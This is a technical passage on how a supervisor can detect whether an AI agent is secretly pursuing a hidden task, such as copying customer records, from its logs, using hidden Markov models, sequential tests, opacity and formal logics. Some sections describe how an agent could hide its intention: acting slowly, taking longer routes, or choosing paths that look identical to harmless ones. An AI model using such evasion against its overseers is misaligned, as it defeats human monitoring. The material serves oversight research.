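Cooperating agents face the same problem when one of them stops following a joint plan. In *Detection of Plan Deviation in Multi-Agent Systems*, Banerjee, Loscalzo and Thompson (2016) consider an agent that knows its teammate's plan but cannot see the teammate's actions. The agent must infer from its own observations whether the teammate has deviated, and at which step.

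The method assumes that a teammate who departs from the plan at some step is equally likely to take any other action. It is therefore useful to an observer who knows the assigned task but has no description of the hidden one. However, it cannot identify which action replaced the planned one or, if there are several teammates, which of them deviated.

The method, called expectation maximisation, begins with a guess, such as a probability of 0.9 that the teammate followed the plan at each step. It then repeats two calculations:

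1. Use the current guess to work out how probable each possible history of the teammate is, given the agent's own observations.
2. For each step, add up the probabilities of the histories that follow the plan there, and use the total as the new guess.

Listing all the histories would take about 10³⁸ operations for one of the paper's problems. The paper instead tracks the teammate's place in the plan, which gives the same answer with far less computation.

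In the main test, two drones search a grid of sixteen squares for a target, and whichever finds it first should send a signal. In one scenario, the first drone receives no signal and later finds the target in a square that the second should already have reached. It correctly infers that the second drone failed to send its signal. The lack of a signal is evidence of this failure only because the first drone has information about when to expect one.

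In the other scenario, the second drone takes a wrong turn, comes across the target early and sends its signal. The first drone correctly concludes that the wrong turn happened at the second step, but a wrong turn at the first step would explain the observations equally well. Both explanations have a probability of about 0.5 for the first two rounds of the calculation, and then a slight difference in weight grows with each round until the first drone is confident in one of them. That confidence is unjustified because the drone receives no new evidence between rounds. A manager who used this method to estimate when an agent switched tasks could be just as overconfident about which of the agent's actions to check.

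Some deviations are undetectable to the observer. Suppose the second drone waits for two steps and then flies straight to the target, skipping two squares it should have searched. It arrives and sends its signal on time, so the first drone observes exactly what it would have if its teammate had followed the plan.

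## When observation cannot settle which task the agent has

The first drone could have gone on watching for ever without learning that its teammate had skipped two squares, because it would have observed the same things either way. In the basic version of the archive, the manager is better off. If she reads enough entries, she can make her chance of a mistake as small as she likes. What an observer can hope for depends on the probabilities that the two tasks give to logs:

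- The distributions may be identical. Every log is then equally probable under both tasks, so no log is evidence for either.
- The distributions may overlap for ever. Some agents then give themselves away, while others leave the question open however long the observer reads.
- The distributions may separate with time, so that the chance of a wrong answer falls towards zero as the log grows.

### The distance between two tasks

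The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. It ranges from 0, when they are identical, to 1. For one log entry, the event "the entry is unusual" has probability 0.4 under H and 0.1 under A, so the distance is 0.3. For longer logs, Kiefer (2018), in *On Computing the Total Variation Distance of Hidden Markov Models*, notes that the difference is largest for the event consisting of all logs that are at least as probable under one model as under the other. With five entries, the logs at least as probable under A as under H are those with at most one unusual entry. Their total probability is 0.92 under A and 0.34 under H, so the distance is 0.58.

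The distance limits how well any test can distinguish H from A. A report of H is an event, so its probability under H can exceed its probability under A by at most the distance. With five entries, a test that flags 90 percent of the agents with H will also flag at least 32 percent of those that are only tidying.

The table shows how the distance grows in the basic version. The last column gives the chance of a wrong answer for an observer who starts with equal priors, like the auditor, and always names the more probable task.

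| Entries | Total variation distance | Chance of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 0.58 | 0.21 |
| 20 | 0.91 | 0.05 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 0.004 |

### Tasks that an observer can tell apart

Kiefer and Sistla call two models distinguishable if, for every error rate ε above zero, some procedure can read a finite part of a single log and identify the right model with probability at least 1 − ε, whichever model produced the log. They prove that two models are distinguishable exactly when the total variation distance between their probability distributions over infinite logs is 1.

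One direction of the proof starts from a procedure with error rate ε. The procedure outputs H with probability at least 1 − ε when H is true and at most ε when A is true, so the distance is at least 1 − 2ε. If such a procedure exists for every ε > 0, the distance must be 1.

For the other direction, suppose that the distance is 1. Then some set of infinite logs has probability 1 under H and 0 under A. In the archive, one such set consists of the logs whose long-run share of unusual entries is 40 percent. The procedure can read only a finite log, but earlier work by Chen and Kiefer shows that finite logs separate H from A nearly as well. For every ε > 0, there is a length k and a list of logs of that length such that the observed log is on the list with probability at least 1 − ε under H and at most ε under A. The procedure reads k entries and checks whether the resulting log is on the list.

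Counting unusual entries is enough in the archive, but Kiefer and Sistla point out that in general the order can matter. Suppose an agent gathering records keeps its share of unusual entries at 10 percent, the same as a tidying agent's, but half of its unusual entries come immediately before another one. Two unusual entries in a row would then start at 5 percent of the positions in its log, compared with 1 percent for tidying, so the tasks would still be distinguishable.

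A computer can check quickly whether the distance is 1. The algorithm solves one linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem, for each state of the first model, so the computing time grows only polynomially with the size of the models. If the two models are distinguishable, Kiefer and Sistla show, they can never reach a point where their futures look alike. There is a constant c above zero such that, whatever the log has been so far, some event in the next m entries has probabilities that differ by at least c, where m is the total number of states. The observer therefore keeps receiving evidence. After N blocks of m entries, choosing the more probable model gives an error of at most

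2 × exp(−c² × N / 18)

This bound proves that the error falls exponentially, but it is a poor estimate of how much the manager has to read. In Kiefer and Sistla's format, the archive has four states, and c can be at most about 0.51. The bound then guarantees an error rate of 5 percent only after about 1,000 entries, although 24 are enough.

Calculating the distance is much harder than checking whether it is 1. For models that produce finite logs, Kiefer proves that no algorithm can decide in every case whether the distance exceeds a given threshold. An algorithm can approximate the distance to any precision, but this is at least as hard as counting the sequences of a given length that a nondeterministic machine accepts, which nobody knows how to do quickly. A manager with a complicated model can therefore find out quickly whether she could ever be almost certain. If she could not, working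 out how often she would misjudge the task from the log may be impractical.

Kiefer and Sistla also describe an alarm that doesn't need a fixed number of entries. In the archive, it could go off once the log is at least 20 times as probable under H as under A. If the agent has H, the alarm eventually goes off with probability 1. If the agent is tidying, the probability that it ever goes off is at most 1/20, even if the manager watches for ever. This is because the probabilities under H of all the logs that end in an alarm add up to at most 1, and each of these logs is at most 1/20 as probable under A, so their probabilities under A add up to at most 1/20. The manager's log r, u, u, r, u sets off this alarm at the fifth entry, when the ratio reaches 28. The cumulative sum rule doesn't guarantee such a lifetime limit on false alarms, because it resets.

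### An agent that needs an opportunity

Suppose an agent with task H begins by looking for an unguarded copy of the customer database. With probability 0.7 it finds one and starts gathering records, which makes four in ten of its entries unusual. Otherwise it gives up and tidies forever, exactly as it would with task A.

The distance between H and A is now 0.7. The event "40 percent of the entries are unusual in the long run" has probability 0.7 under H and 0 under A. No event has a larger difference in probability, because an agent with H that found nothing produces the same logs as a tidying agent.

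If the log looks innocent for ever, the manager can use Bayes' rule on that fact. It has probability 1 under A and 0.3 under H, so

odds of H = (0.05 / 0.95) × 0.3 ≈ 0.0158

This is a probability of about 0.016. Her belief falls towards it from 0.05 during the early entries and then stays there. Darwin and Kiefer give the general rule. When one of two models produces the log, the likelihood ratio of the other model to the true one converges to a finite limit with probability 1. This limit is zero with probability 1 exactly when the models are distinguishable. For a tidying agent here, the limit is 0.3.

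Of a thousand such agents, 50 would have H. About 35 of them would find an opportunity and eventually become obvious, while the other 15 would remain among 965 agents with innocent-looking logs. Whether those 15 are dangerous depends on whether an opportunity could still come later, and in this model it can't. If an opportunity could arise at any entry with the same small probability, every agent with H would eventually find one, and the distance would be 1. But if that probability were one in a thousand, the manager would wait an average of 1,000 entries before there was anything to detect.

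Several short logs can help when one long log does not. Kiefer and Sistla compare an observer who has a single log with one who can see many logs that start from the same state. If two models are not identical, some short sequence of entries is more probable under one than under the other, and the second observer can count how often that sequence occurs. Suppose the manager restarts the agent four times, and it has a 0.7 chance of finding the database in each run. Four innocent runs have probability 0.3⁴, or 0.0081, under H, and her belief in H falls to about 0.0004. This assumes that the agent has the same task every time and that the runs are independent.

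In the version of the archive with a switch, the possible logs of an agent that had H from the beginning also overlap with those of an agent that started out tidying. With probability 0.02, the tidying agent changes to H right after its first entry. From then on, its log has the same distribution as that of an agent that always had H, so only the first entry could distinguish them. The distance between the log distributions for the two starting tasks is therefore at most 0.986. The manager can become almost certain that the agent has H now without ever learning for sure when the agent got that task.

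### A hidden task or a fault

Suppose the company also knows of a fault, F. An agent with this fault is trying to tidy, but its index of the archive is corrupt, so it keeps opening the wrong folders. Four in ten of its log entries are unusual, in the same random pattern as under H. The manager assigns prior probabilities of 0.90 to A and 0.05 each to H and F. If the task is fixed and the log is r, u, u, r, u, her beliefs change as follows.

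| | A (tidying) | H (gathering records) | F (faulty) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| After r | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| After r, u, u | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| After r, u, u, r, u | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.38 |

Her belief that something is wrong has risen from 0.10 to 0.76, and more entries like these would bring it close to 1. But every entry multiplies the probabilities of H and F by the same factor, so the two remain equally likely and her belief in H can never rise above 0.5.

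The priors therefore matter however long the log is, unlike in the two-task model, where a long enough log outweighs any prior between 0 and 1. If the manager thought faults were nine times as common as hidden tasks, with priors of 0.09 and 0.01, the same log would lead her to assign probability 0.68 to F and 0.08 to H, and no log could raise the probability of H above 0.1.

The log can justify stopping the agent and investigating it, but not concluding that it deceived its supervisor, because the agent may only have a corrupt index and be making errors. To distinguish H from F, the manager needs evidence on which they differ. If agents with H contact an outside server at one entry in twenty and faulty agents never do, the auditor's record of network traffic would separate them. After 100 entries without any contact, the odds of H against F would fall by a factor of about 170.

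Two models can give every sequence of observations the same probability even when their hidden parts differ. Suppose a tidying agent in the archive with messy and neat folders moves to a randomly chosen folder before every entry. Each entry is then unusual with probability 0.1, independently of the rest, as in the model without folders. A program can check for such matches using linear algebra and a small set of test sequences. If two models with m states in total give different probabilities to any sequence, they do so for some sequence shorter than m.

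### How long a decision takes

The statistician Abraham Wald developed a test for cases where two hypotheses are distinguishable and observations arrive one at a time. The observer chooses two tolerated error rates. Let α be the probability of reporting H when A is true, and β the probability of reporting A when H is true. She keeps multiplying the likelihood ratios of H to A and stops as follows:

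- If the product reaches (1 − β) / α, she reports H.
- If it falls to β / (1 − α), she reports A.
- Otherwise, she reads another entry.

With both error rates at 0.05, the thresholds are 19 and 1/19. The product after each entry in the manager's log is 0.67, 2.7, 10.7, 7.1 and 28.4, so the test accepts H at the fifth entry. The manager's belief in H is then only 0.600, because it also depends on her prior, which Wald's test ignores.

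As with the detection delay, Wald's formula for the average length of the test divides the average total at the end by the size of the average change per entry, 0.311 under H and 0.226 under A:

average entries if H is true ≈ (0.95 × log 19 − 0.05 × log 19) / 0.311 ≈ 8.5

average entries if A is true ≈ (0.95 × log 19 − 0.05 × log 19) / 0.226 ≈ 11.7

A direct calculation that includes the overshoot gives about 11 and 13 entries. A fixed-length test needs 24 for the same error rates. Wald's test needs fewer because it stops early when the first entries are clear. Darwin and Kiefer note that it is optimal among tests that don't fix the number of observations in advance.

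For a manager to move from a belief of 0.05 to 0.95, the odds must rise from 1:19 to 19:1. That is a factor of 361, whose natural logarithm is 5.89. If H is true, this takes about 5.89 / 0.311, or 19 entries on average, and slightly more because of the overshoot. An agent that gathers records very carefully would take far longer to expose. If 11 percent of its entries were unusual, and the manager knew this figure, each entry would add an average of only 0.00054 to the log odds, and she would need about 11,000 entries. This agent is still distinguishable from a tidying one, so the manager would eventually get an answer, but possibly long after the agent has finished.

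Wald's formula assumes that successive entries are independent once the task is known. In a hidden Markov model with more states, entries usually depend on each other even then, and a single observation can carry unlimited information. Kiefer and Sistla give an example with two symbols, a and b, in which the next b changes the likelihood ratio more after a longer run of a's.

Darwin and Kiefer show that a simple rule survives all the same. Over a long log, the average change in the log likelihood ratio per observation settles down to a fixed slope with probability 1. For small error rates, the average length of the test is roughly

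log α / slope

where both numbers are negative, α is the tolerated probability of reporting the wrong model, and the slope is that of the wrong model's log likelihood ratio. In their example with brain signals recorded during sleep, the slope is about −0.008 for each 30-second interval. An error rate of 1 percent would therefore take about 580 intervals, or nearly five hours of sleep.

The slope can depend on what happens early in the log, though a model with m states has at most m² + 1 possible slopes. Two special values change how the test behaves:

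- A slope of minus infinity means that an observation eventually occurs that the wrong model cannot produce. The average length of the test then stays below a fixed limit, however small the tolerated error.
- A slope of zero means that the evidence dries up, and the test may never stop.

In one of Darwin and Kiefer's examples, the first observation leads with probability 1/2 to a part of the model where both hypotheses predict the same observations, so the likelihood ratio stays at 3/2 forever. With error rates of 1/4, the test stops only when the ratio reaches 3 or 1/3, so half of all tests never end.

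Wald's test would have the same problem with the agent that needs an opportunity. For a tidying agent, the ratio settles at 0.3 and never falls to 1/19. The manager would test nearly every honest agent indefinitely, so she would have to set a time limit and accept that some agents with H will pass. A computer can check in polynomial time whether the test is certain to end. Darwin and Kiefer's method for finding the probability that it doesn't end needs only moderate memory but may take exponential time.

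### Opacity

Engineers and computer scientists who study confidentiality often ignore probabilities and track only the set of possible states. Yin (2019) describes the method in *Estimation and Verification of Partially-Observed Discrete-Event Systems*. After each observation, the observer takes every state the system could have been in and finds all the states it could have moved to while producing that observation. The resulting set contains the states consistent with the observations so far, which are the states to which the filter would assign positive probability.

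If the set of possible states contains only faulty states, the observer knows the fault has happened. If it contains only normal states, the observer knows the fault has not happened. If it contains both, the observer can't tell. Yin calls a system diagnosable if, after any fault, the observer eventually knows that it happened.

Opacity reverses the point of view, since the system now has a secret to protect. Some of its states are secret, and a passive observer knows how the system works but sees only part of what happens. The system is current-state opaque if no sequence of observations ever leaves a set that contains only secret states. The observer can then never be certain that the system is in a secret state at that moment. Related definitions cover the past:

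- A system is initial-state opaque if the observer can never be certain that it started in a secret state.
- It is infinite-step opaque if the observer can never be certain that it was in a secret state at any particular earlier moment, even with the help of later observations.

The archive is opaque if having task H is the secret. Both tasks can produce r and both can produce u, so the set of possible tasks is {A, H} after every log. Suppose the manager has read eight entries, six of them unusual. The odds of H are then

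(1 / 19) × 4⁶ × (2/3)² ≈ 96

and she is 99 percent sure that the agent is gathering records. The system is still opaque, because a tidying agent could have produced the same log, although the chance of any log with six or more unusual entries out of eight is only about 1 in 43,000.

So the basic version of the archive is both distinguishable and opaque. If the agent has H, the manager will almost certainly become as confident of that as she wants to be, but the agent can always claim that it was tidying and had bad luck. If company rules let her dismiss a contractor only on proof, opacity protects the contractor. If she only wants to decide whether to stop the agent, 99 percent confidence is probably enough.

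A single revealing action removes the opacity. Suppose an agent with task H sends a file to an outside address in one entry out of a hundred, and a tidying agent never does. The first such entry reduces the set of possible tasks to {H}. This conclusion is justified only if tidying agents never send files outside. If the manager has overlooked one legitimate reason for doing so, the conclusion may be false. A method that records only what is possible, and not how probable it is, cannot express that a tidying agent would do this very rarely.

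Checking opacity can take a lot of computation, because a system with n states can have up to 2ⁿ sets of possible states. According to Yin, the problem is PSPACE-complete, so no known algorithm is fast on every system. Tracking the current set of possible states while the system runs takes much less computation. Diagnosability is also easier to check than opacity. A program can check it in polynomial time by building two copies of the system and searching for a pair of arbitrarily long runs, one with a fault and one without, that produce the same observations.

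### Measuring how much the observations reveal

In *Probabilistic Opacity for Markov Decision Processes*, Bérard, Chatterjee and Sznajder (2014) point out that opacity is a yes-or-no property. They instead measure probabilistic disclosure, the probability that the system behaves in a way that reveals the secret. If the system also involves choices, such as which folder to open next, they measure this probability under the choices that make it highest.

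In the archive whose log can include files sent outside, every agent with H eventually reveals its task, so the disclosure for an endless log is 0.05, the prior probability of H. Within the first 100 entries, it is about 0.03. In the archive without that entry, the disclosure is zero even though the manager can become 99.9 percent sure, because disclosure measures only how often the observer reaches certainty.

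Entropy takes the degree of confidence into account. The entropy of a yes-or-no question with probability p is

−p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

The entropy of a yes-or-no question is 1 bit when both answers are equally probable and 0 when the observer is certain. *Synthesis of Dynamic Masks for Information-Theoretic Opacity in Stochastic Systems* (Udupa, Shi and Fu, 2025) defines the opacity of a hidden Markov model as the average entropy that remains, after a fixed number of observations, about whether the system is in a secret state. One of its motivating examples is an observer who tries to infer from traffic cameras whether a self-driving taxi has reached a particular destination.

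For the manager, the entropy is 0.29 bits before she reads anything. After five entries of the basic version it averages 0.20 bits, so most of the uncertainty remains. Individual logs vary a lot around this average. After her own log r, u, u, r, u, the belief is 0.600 and the entropy is 0.97 bits, more than three times its starting value. She was fairly sure that the agent was tidying before she read the log, and now she is unsure.

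This measure is symmetrical, as Udupa and colleagues emphasise. It is equally low whether the observer is confident that the system is in a secret state or confident that it isn't. The entropy also has to be compared with its starting value. If H and A produced identical logs, the manager would learn nothing from them, and the entropy would stay at 0.29 bits. That is well below the maximum of 1 bit only because the manager thought H improbable to begin with.

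### Hiding what the agent is about to do

A supervisor often wants to know that an agent is going to copy the customer records before it does so. In *Secure Your Intention*, Yang and Yin (2020) extend opacity to such cases by treating the intention to reach a secret state as the secret. They call this pre-opacity and relate it to the estimation task of prediction, as they relate current-state opacity to filtering and infinite-step opacity to smoothing.

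In their opening example, a robot wants to attack a target without revealing its intention early enough for the defenders to prepare. The shortest route takes three actions, but only robots heading for the target begin with its first action, so an observer knows the robot's intention two steps ahead. A longer route takes five actions, and the observer doesn't see the first one. Up to the last step, the visible actions match those of another route that need not lead to the target, so the robot hides its intention until it arrives.

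Yang and Yin define two versions, each with a number of steps K:

- Under K-step instant pre-opacity, the observer can never be certain, K or more steps ahead, that the system will be in a secret state at a particular moment.
- Under K-step trajectory pre-opacity, the observer can never be certain, K steps ahead, that the system will visit a secret state at all, whether or not she can tell when.

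The trajectory version is stricter than the instant version. Suppose the archive agent has opened a backup folder, and in every possible continuation it copies the customer records, after one more action in some and after two in others. The manager knows that the copying will happen but not when. The system may satisfy the instant version here, but it fails the trajectory version for K = 1. The trajectory version is the one that matters to a manager who only wants to stop the agent in time, because she can act without knowing the exact moment.

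"Intention" here describes the routes open to the system. If every route from the present state leads to the records, the system counts as intending to reach them, even if it gets there by accident. If any harmless route remains possible, however improbable, the observer can't be certain of the intention. We can therefore learn little from pre-opacity about an agent in the archive, where tidying nearly always remains possible.

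All these definitions except disclosure and entropy require that the secret stay hidden whatever the system does. An agent that can choose its own path needs only one path that keeps the secret hidden. Huang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Existential Opacity for Discrete-Event Systems with State Observations*, define a weaker property for this case. A system is existentially opaque if at least one secret path produces the same observations as some path that isn't secret.

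Their example has four places, and the observer can't tell place 1 from place 3 or place 2 from place 4. Place 2 is secret, and the agent starts at place 1. If it goes straight to place 2 and then to place 4, the observer can work out that it visited place 2, because no other path gives the same observations. If it waits one step at place 1 before going to place 2, the observations match those of a harmless trip through places 3 and 4. The system isn't opaque, because the first path reveals the secret visit, even though the second hides it. A supervisor who shows that her system isn't opaque has therefore shown only that some ways of pursuing a hidden task would expose it. To show that every way would expose it, she has to show that the system isn't existentially opaque.

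## Stating in logic what the observer can find out

Before a supervisor can show that her log would expose an agent with a hidden task, she has to define what counts as exposing it. Suppose the manager tells her director, "If the agent is gathering customer records, I will probably notice soon." This sentence combines a fact about the agent (its task is H), a time limit ("soon"), and two probabilities. The first, expressed by "probably", is the chance that the agent produces a log that makes her suspicious. The second is her degree of belief in H. She never sees the task itself, so "notice" can only mean that this belief passes some level.

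Checking the claim requires a definite value for each part. Suppose "soon" means within three log entries, and the manager has noticed once her belief in H reaches 0.35, the point at which she would open the agent's folders herself. The task is fixed and her prior is 0.05, as in the basic version of the archive.

### Three entries checked by hand

For the probability of H to rise from 0.05 to 0.35, its odds must increase by a factor of about 10.2. Two unusual entries multiply the odds by 16, or by 10.7 if there is also a routine entry, which is still just enough. With only one unusual entry, the odds increase by a factor of at most 4. The belief therefore reaches 0.35 exactly when at least two of the three entries are unusual.

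| Log | Highest belief in H | Probability under H | Probability under A |
|---|---|---|---|
| u, u, u | 0.771 | 0.064 | 0.001 |
| u, u, r | 0.457 | 0.096 | 0.009 |
| u, r, u | 0.360 | 0.096 | 0.009 |
| r, u, u | 0.360 | 0.096 | 0.009 |
| One unusual entry | 0.174 at most | 0.432 | 0.243 |
| No unusual entry | 0.034 | 0.216 | 0.729 |

The first four rows add up to 0.352 under H and 0.028 under A. The 0.352 is the detection rate, the share of agents with H that the manager notices, and the 0.028 is the false alarm rate, the share of tidying agents she wrongly suspects. The detection rate is close to the threshold of 0.35 only by coincidence. The threshold is a degree of confidence the manager chose, while the detection rate depends on how often agents with H produce suspicious logs.

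So the manager's claim is false, because she would notice only about one in three agents that have H. Other readings of her sentence give different probabilities. The probability that the agent has H and she notices is 0.05 × 0.352, or about 0.018. The probability that her belief reaches 0.35, whatever the task, is about 0.044. In a thousand assignments she would become suspicious about 44 times, and in about 18 of those the agent would have H.

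The time limit can also be ambiguous. With the log u, u, r, the belief reaches a threshold of 0.4 at the second entry but falls below it at the third. The detection rate is 0.16 if the belief has to reach 0.4 at some point within three entries, and 0.064 if it has to be at least 0.4 after the third. To write the requirement in a formal language, the manager has to choose between such readings, and a computer can then do the calculation when there are too many logs to list by hand.

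### POCTL*: hidden states and log entries

Zhang and colleagues call their language for hidden Markov models POCTL*, short for Probabilistic Observation CTL*. It extends an older logic for Markov chains whose states are visible. For the archive, its main ingredients are these:

- A and H are labels, each true when the agent has that task.
- Xᵤ φ means that the present entry is unusual and that φ is true from the next entry on. Xᵣ φ is the same for a routine entry.
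- φ U≤n ψ means that ψ becomes true within n steps and that φ is true at every step before then. Without the n, there is no time limit.
- P≥p(φ) means that φ comes true with probability at least p. The bound can also use ≤, < or >.

Formulas can be joined with "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not". The statement that the model produces the manager's log r, u, u, r, u with probability at least 0.02 becomes

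P≥0.02(Xᵣ Xᵤ Xᵤ Xᵣ Xᵤ true)

The language can also combine what the manager sees with what she doesn't. In the version of the archive with a switch, suppose she wants to state that the agent tidies until some unusual entry and has task H immediately afterwards. She can write

P≤0.1(A U (A ∧ Xᵤ H))

This is true of an agent that starts out tidying, because it will switch eventually and the last entry before the switch is unusual with probability 0.1. Without the second A, the probability is 0.46, because the shorter formula is also true if the last tidying entry is routine and the agent's first entry with task H is unusual. It is easy to make a mistake like this and not notice it in the result.

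Formulas with P can also apply to beliefs, so P≥0.35(H) is true of the manager's belief after r, u, u, which gives H a probability of 0.360. She might therefore try to express "within three entries my belief in H reaches 0.35" as

true U≤2 P≥0.35(H)

But this formula doesn't mean what the manager wants, because when a formula with P is inside a temporal operator, POCTL* evaluates it at the agent's actual hidden state, as if the observer were certain of that state. The formula is then true of every agent with H and of no tidying agent, so she would seem to have a perfect detector.

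She can get the right answer by working out for herself which logs would raise her belief to 0.35, and listing them:

P≥0.3((Xᵤ Xᵤ true) ∨ (Xᵤ Xᵣ Xᵤ true) ∨ (Xᵣ Xᵤ Xᵤ true))

This formula is true for H, where the probability is 0.352, and false for A, where it is 0.028. The same approach works for any fixed number of entries, because the log determines the belief. However, thirty entries allow over a billion logs, and each prior would need its own list.

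### Distribution temporal logic: conditions on the belief

Jones, Schwager and Belta (2013), in *Distribution Temporal Logic*, let the belief itself appear in the formula. They had robots in mind, which are often unsure of their own position or of whether an object is a target or an obstacle. In their language, a condition on the hidden state is a set of states, such as H. A condition on the belief has the form f(b) < 0, where b is the current belief and f can be any function of it. For the manager, a suitable condition is

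q: 0.35 − b(H) < 0

which is true when her belief in H is above 0.35. The temporal operators are "until", "eventually" and "next", written ○. There is no operator with a time limit, so "within three entries" takes three nested uses of "next":

H ∧ ○(q ∨ ○(q ∨ ○ q))

The condition on the belief begins with ○ because the first belief in the sequence is the prior, which comes before any entry. The whole formula means that the agent has H and the manager notices within three entries. With A in place of H, it describes a false alarm.

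Because f can be any function, the manager can also put conditions on her uncertainty. In Jones and colleagues' example, someone repeatedly flips one of three coins that land heads at different rates. The observer should keep watching until the entropy of its belief falls below a threshold, and then name the most probable coin. Jones and colleagues point out that POCTL* can express neither half of this rule. The probability that POCTL* assigns to a formula at a belief is a weighted average over the hidden states, and entropy is not such an average. POCTL* can compare the probability of a coin with a fixed number, but not with the probability of another coin. For the same reason, a manager who also has to consider a faulty agent, F, could not state in POCTL* that H has become more probable than F.

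An entropy rule needs a carefully chosen threshold. The manager's uncertainty is 0.29 bits before she reads anything, so a rule to stop below 0.3 bits would make her report A without opening the log.

Jones and colleagues define the probability that a formula was true of a process the observer has already watched. The language has no symbol like P for the probability of a future event. If the log is u, u, u, the manager knows that her belief passed 0.35, and only the task remains uncertain. The formula with H is true with probability 0.771, which is the chance that her suspicion was correct, and the formula with A is true with probability 0.229, which is the chance that it was mistaken.

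Jones and colleagues provide a procedure for calculating such probabilities from a single record. The detection rate requires calculating in advance how often a model will satisfy a formula, a harder problem that they leave to future work. Their version of the logic also includes only statements that a finite record can establish, so the manager can write "my belief eventually passes 0.35" but not "my belief never passes 0.35".

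### Probabilistic epistemic logic: beliefs about beliefs

So far only the manager has had beliefs, but the auditor may want to know what the manager will conclude, and an agent may consider what she is likely to think. Epistemic logic, which goes back to the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka, has formulas about what someone knows, and these can be nested to describe what one person knows about another's knowledge. In its classical form, a person either knows something or doesn't. The computer scientists Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern added probabilities, so that a formula can mean "the manager gives H a probability of at least 0.35".

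Milch and Koller (2013), in *Probabilistic Models for Agents' Beliefs and Decisions*, use a restricted version of Fagin and Halpern's logic that is easier to compute with. Its central operator, in a slightly simplified notation, is

Bel(a, i, ≥r, φ)

which means that agent a, at stage i of its observations, gives φ a probability of at least r. A related operator covers conditional beliefs, such as how probable H would be if the next entry were unusual. Fagin and Halpern's logic lacks this operator, but it allows more general comparisons, for example that someone considers H at least twice as probable as F.

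If the stage is the number of entries seen so far, the manager's suspicion after three entries is Bel(manager, 3, ≥0.35, H). Now consider an agent that knows its own task and the probabilities in the table but has not yet produced any entries:

Bel(agent, 0, ≥0.9, not Bel(manager, 3, ≥0.35, H))

This means the agent is at least 90 percent sure that the manager will not suspect it after three entries. It is true of a tidying agent, whose probability is 0.972, and false of an agent with H, whose probability is 0.648. When the agent is software, its "belief" is just the probability that follows from what it has observed.

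Each possible world in this logic specifies the agent's task, the log and everything else that matters. All the agents start with the same prior over worlds, and each updates it by ruling out the worlds that conflict with what it has observed. In general, the number of worlds grows exponentially with the number of variables. Milch and Koller avoid listing them by using a Bayesian network, a diagram that shows which variables depend directly on which others. Their program adds a new true-or-false variable to the network for every belief in the formula. The variable for the manager's suspicion depends on three entries. The program goes through their eight combinations, calculates the probability of H for each, and marks the suspicion as true in the four that have at least two unusual entries. It can then treat the suspicion like any other variable, and calculates that its probability is 0.044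 overall and 0.352 given H. Each further entry doubles the number of combinations.

Milch and Koller illustrate the logic with a fictional crisis in which Iraq may buy anthrax to use against American troops. The troops have a vaccine, which the United States initially thinks has a 0.8 probability of working. Iraq may have tested the vaccine, and would not buy anthrax unless it had found that the vaccine fails. To build a missile, Iraq would have to use a plant that is prone to fires, which American satellites could see. If they see a fire, the United States can infer that Iraq is building the missile and must have bought anthrax, so the vaccine probably doesn't work. Someone's action is therefore evidence about something only they have observed. The manager could reason the same way if the auditor, who can see the network traffic, suddenly suspended the agent.

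The common prior is a serious restriction. The logic can represent the auditor disagreeing with the manager because he has seen the network traffic. But if he starts with a prior of 0.5 for H and she starts with 0.05, somebody has to add to the model the past observations that made him more suspicious, which Milch and Koller concede may be impractical. They also assume that everyone reasons perfectly, and their method for deriving actions from preferences covers only one decision-maker.

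### How a computer checks a POCTL* formula

Model checking is the use of a program to determine whether a formula is true of a model. Zhang and colleagues describe two methods for POCTL*. The one they call direct reduces the problem to an ordinary Markov chain:

1. Combine each hidden state with each possible entry. The archive then has four states, which are A with r, A with u, H with r and H with u.
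2. Rewrite the formula to match. Xᵤ φ becomes "the entry is u, and φ is true at the next step", which needs no special operator because the entry is now part of the state.
3. Use an existing algorithm for Markov chains to calculate the probability of the rewritten formula from each state, average over the possible first entries, and compare the result with the bound.

If one P operator is nested inside another, the program starts with the innermost, finds the states that satisfy it, and gives those states a new label. To check a formula at a belief, it averages the results for the individual states, weighted by the belief. At the manager's prior, the result for the formula that lists the suspicious logs is 0.05 × 0.352 + 0.95 × 0.028, or 0.044.

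The computing time grows polynomially with the size of the model but exponentially with the length of the formula. The other method translates the formula into an automaton. Its computing time is doubly exponential in the formula's length, but it avoids creating a state for every combination of hidden state and observation.

### A robot that hands over an object

In *Marimba*, Hernández, Eder and colleagues (2015) present a program that carries out the direct method. As far as they knew, it was the first tool to check hidden Markov models in this way. They tested it on Bert2, a humanoid robot in Bristol that hands objects to people. To know when to let go, the robot has to infer from the forces on its fingers whether the person has taken hold.

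The model has four hidden states: the robot is not holding the object, the robot is picking it up, the robot is holding it out, or the user is grabbing it. Each observation is a pair of electric currents in the motors of two finger joints. There were 56,404 possible pairs, too many for the program to handle, so Hernández and colleagues sorted them into 13 groups. They then used recordings of 50 handovers to estimate the model's probabilities, and checked three properties.

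| Property | True when the model starts in | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| With probability above 0.88, the next four readings fall into certain groups | User grabbing | 28.55 seconds |
| With probability at least 0.9, the robot holds the object until the user grabs it, and then lets go | Robot holding | About 0.06 seconds |
| With probability below 0.05, the robot goes from holding the object straight to not holding it or picking it up | All four states | About 0.06 seconds |

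The four readings had a probability of 0.892 if the user was grabbing the object and 0.0075 if the robot was only holding it out, so they would be strong evidence of a grab. The "all four states" result for the property about letting go too soon is less informative than it sounds. The formula first requires the robot to be holding the object, so its probability is zero in the other three states whatever the robot does next.

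Hernández and colleagues say the results make them confident that Bert2 performs the handover reliably. But the program checked the model, whose accuracy depends on the 50 recorded handovers it was based on. If the robot let go too soon in one handover out of twenty, the probability that none of the 50 recordings showed the fault would still be about 0.08. The model could then make the fault look much rarer than it is.

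The same caution applies to the manager's detection rate. A program could prove that the rate is at least 0.3 in her model, but the proof would depend on the 0.4 in her table, the probability that an agent with H produces an unusual entry. If the actual probability is only 0.2, she would notice about 10 percent of the agents with H.

The false alarm rate can also be wrong if some folders are messy and the manager ignores this. For a tidying agent that stays in one folder for all three entries, the rate is 0.06, about twice what she calculated. If that folder is messy, the rate is 0.43, higher than her detection rate. Model checking finds none of these errors, because the program takes the probabilities as given.

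### Questions that no program can always answer

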